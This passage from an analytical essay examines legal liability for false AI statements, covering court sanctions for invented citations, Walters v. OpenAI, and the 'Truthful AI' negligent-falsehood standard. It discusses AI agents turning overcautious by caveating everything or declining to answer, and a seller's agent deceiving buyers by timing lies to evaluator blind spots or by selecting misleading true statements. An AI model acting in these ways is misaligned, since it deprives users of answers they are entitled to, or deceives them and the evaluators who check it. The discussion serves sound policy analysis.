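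These comparisons are rough, because different judges handled different cases. But a New York appeals court listed similar considerations in *Deutsche Bank v. LeTennier*, where it imposed $5,000 in sanctions for 23 invented authorities in five filings. Sugar (2026), in *A Spoonful Of Sugar*, says courts now consider the number of inventions, whether the lawyer corrected them, whether the lawyer continued after a warning, and how much the inventions affected the case. Some courts also consider remorse.

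An apology doesn't always help much. Mondaq's *Sanctions For Misuse Of AI In Court Submissions Increasing Sharply* describes an Illinois case from December 2025 in which a large firm apologised, investigated and retrained its lawyers, and the court still fined it $50,000. The partner who had used ChatGPT paid another $10,000. She said she hadn't realised it could invent cases, but she had written about the dangers of unverified AI output, and another court had already sanctioned her for at least 12 invalid citations. The lead lawyer pointed out that only one of the brief's 58 citations was invented. The other side then found 14 places where the cited cases didn't support what the firm had said about them.

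A dishonest lawyer could invent a case and blame the software. Since failing to check is itself an offence, the excuse would only reduce the penalty from the one for bad faith to the one for carelessness. Misdescribing a real case is safer than inventing one, because anyone can look up whether a case exists. The judge in the April 2026 case left completely mischaracterised holdings out of the list of fabrications, though he called them grossly misleading and said they might deserve sanctions.

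### Walters v. OpenAI

Air Canada and the lawyers had used an AI system's words in their own business, whereas the defendant in *Walters v. OpenAI*, decided in Georgia in May 2025, was the system's developer. A journalist, Fred Riehl, had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and it falsely replied that the lawsuit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzlement. Riehl doubted this at once and confirmed within 90 minutes that it was false. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation and lost.

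The court's reasoning on fault was nearly the opposite of that in *Moffatt*. Goldman (2025) explains in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* that Walters argued OpenAI was negligent to release a product it knew would hallucinate. The court replied that this would make OpenAI liable for every error, however careful it had been, which is strict liability rather than negligence. Walters had offered no evidence of what a reasonable publisher would have done. As a public figure, he also had to show "actual malice", meaning OpenAI knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. The court found no actual malice because OpenAI had worked hard to reduce hallucinations and had warned users about them.

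Fault was one of three grounds, each enough to defeat the claim. The court also held that a reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact and that Walters had suffered no loss. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) adds that he couldn't recover punitive damages because he had never asked OpenAI for a correction or retraction, as Georgia law requires.

Goldman criticises the court for judging care by industry practice, because OpenAI is large enough to set that practice. The court also relies heavily on disclaimers. If a seller responded by having its agent end every message with "figures may be wrong", a buyer who took the warning seriously would have to check every figure, and the agent's claims would be worth very little to either side.

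### A standard of care for the AI system

The courts in these cases decide whether a person or company took care. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) proposes a similar test for the AI system's own statements. AI systems would have to avoid "negligent falsehoods", meaning statements that are unacceptably likely to be false when an AI system could feasibly have recognised this. The standard applies regardless of why the system made the statement. Unlike negligent misrepresentation, it also requires no proof of harm, because tracing the harm from a statement is slow and expensive.

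Their main argument is that nobody knows how to establish what an arbitrary AI system believes. Later lie detectors, which work less well on unfamiliar kinds of lie, have not removed this difficulty. A rule against lying also gives developers a reason to let their systems believe profitable falsehoods, since it allows a system to state any falsehood it believes. The seller who leaves old stock files in place because they win orders does this. And a large system may have no single part that both contains the correct information and communicates with the customer, much as a company's spokeswoman may sincerely repeat what her colleagues know to be false.

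Evans and colleagues suggest two ways to decide whether a falsehood was negligent. Evaluators could put other AI systems of the same kind in the same situation. If almost all of them, given the same stock file, answer "12" or "I don't know", the answer "40" was negligent. Or evaluators could score the statement's accuracy from 0 to 1, have benchmark systems score it too, and Judge it negligent if both scores fell below a threshold, which could rise as models improved. In either case, the developer or the principal would be responsible, including for failing to supply information that the system should have had.

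The standard does not depend on how capable a company's AI system is. If it did, companies could escape it by deploying weak systems. Like a review rule that sets the same limit for every seller, the standard is harsh on honest sellers with poor models, though they can tell their agents to say "I don't know" more often.

One objection is that agents would become too cautious. An agent can avoid negligent falsehoods by attaching a warning to everything or by declining to answer, and honest advisers are known to withhold useful advice when a rule is harsh. Evans and colleagues expect users to find constant caveats irritating and to choose systems that use fewer. This seems optimistic in a market where every seller faces the same penalty. They also propose that sanctions rise steeply with the severity of a falsehood, which would help more. One formula they offer for rating whole systems gives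 each claim a weight of

(1 − accuracy)^a,

where a larger a puts more weight on the worst falsehoods. If a is 3, a claim with an accuracy of 0.1 counts almost six times as much as one with an accuracy of 0.5, and a claim with an accuracy of 0.9 hardly counts at all.

Someone also has to decide what is true. Evans and colleagues warn that a government or an industry could capture the evaluators, or that old rulings could become dogma, and they mention the Ministry of Truth in Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. They would therefore let AI systems express almost any view with suitable caveats, and have evaluators rely on evidence more than precedent. They lean towards having several evaluating bodies, although this also makes it more likely that someone captures one of them. The danger is small for a stock count, because a file and a delivery receipt are usually enough to check it. It would be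 greater for a claim that one supplier's goods are the safest on the market.

The hardest problem is a liar who just meets the standard of care. Before its agent speaks, a seller could run the evaluators' test itself by showing the stock file to several common models. If many of them misread it, the agent could safely give the false figure too. A rule that only counts false claims would let the seller save its lies for the largest orders, whereas here it has to wait for a file that other models misread. But the seller writes the files, so it could make the important ones confusing. Evans and colleagues would hold a principal responsible for misleading its own system, so somebody would still have to investigate the principal's conduct.

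Comparison with other systems also fails if they all have the same incentives. Evans and colleagues acknowledge that competing sales agents might all make the same false claims, in which case none would look negligent. They suggest that evaluators could build their own honest system for comparison, but doing this in every market would be expensive. They also warn that a standard that is expensive to meet but easy to evade would hurt legitimate companies more than unscrupulous ones. The standard also covers only false statements, so a seller's agent could still mislead a buyer by choosing which true statements to make.
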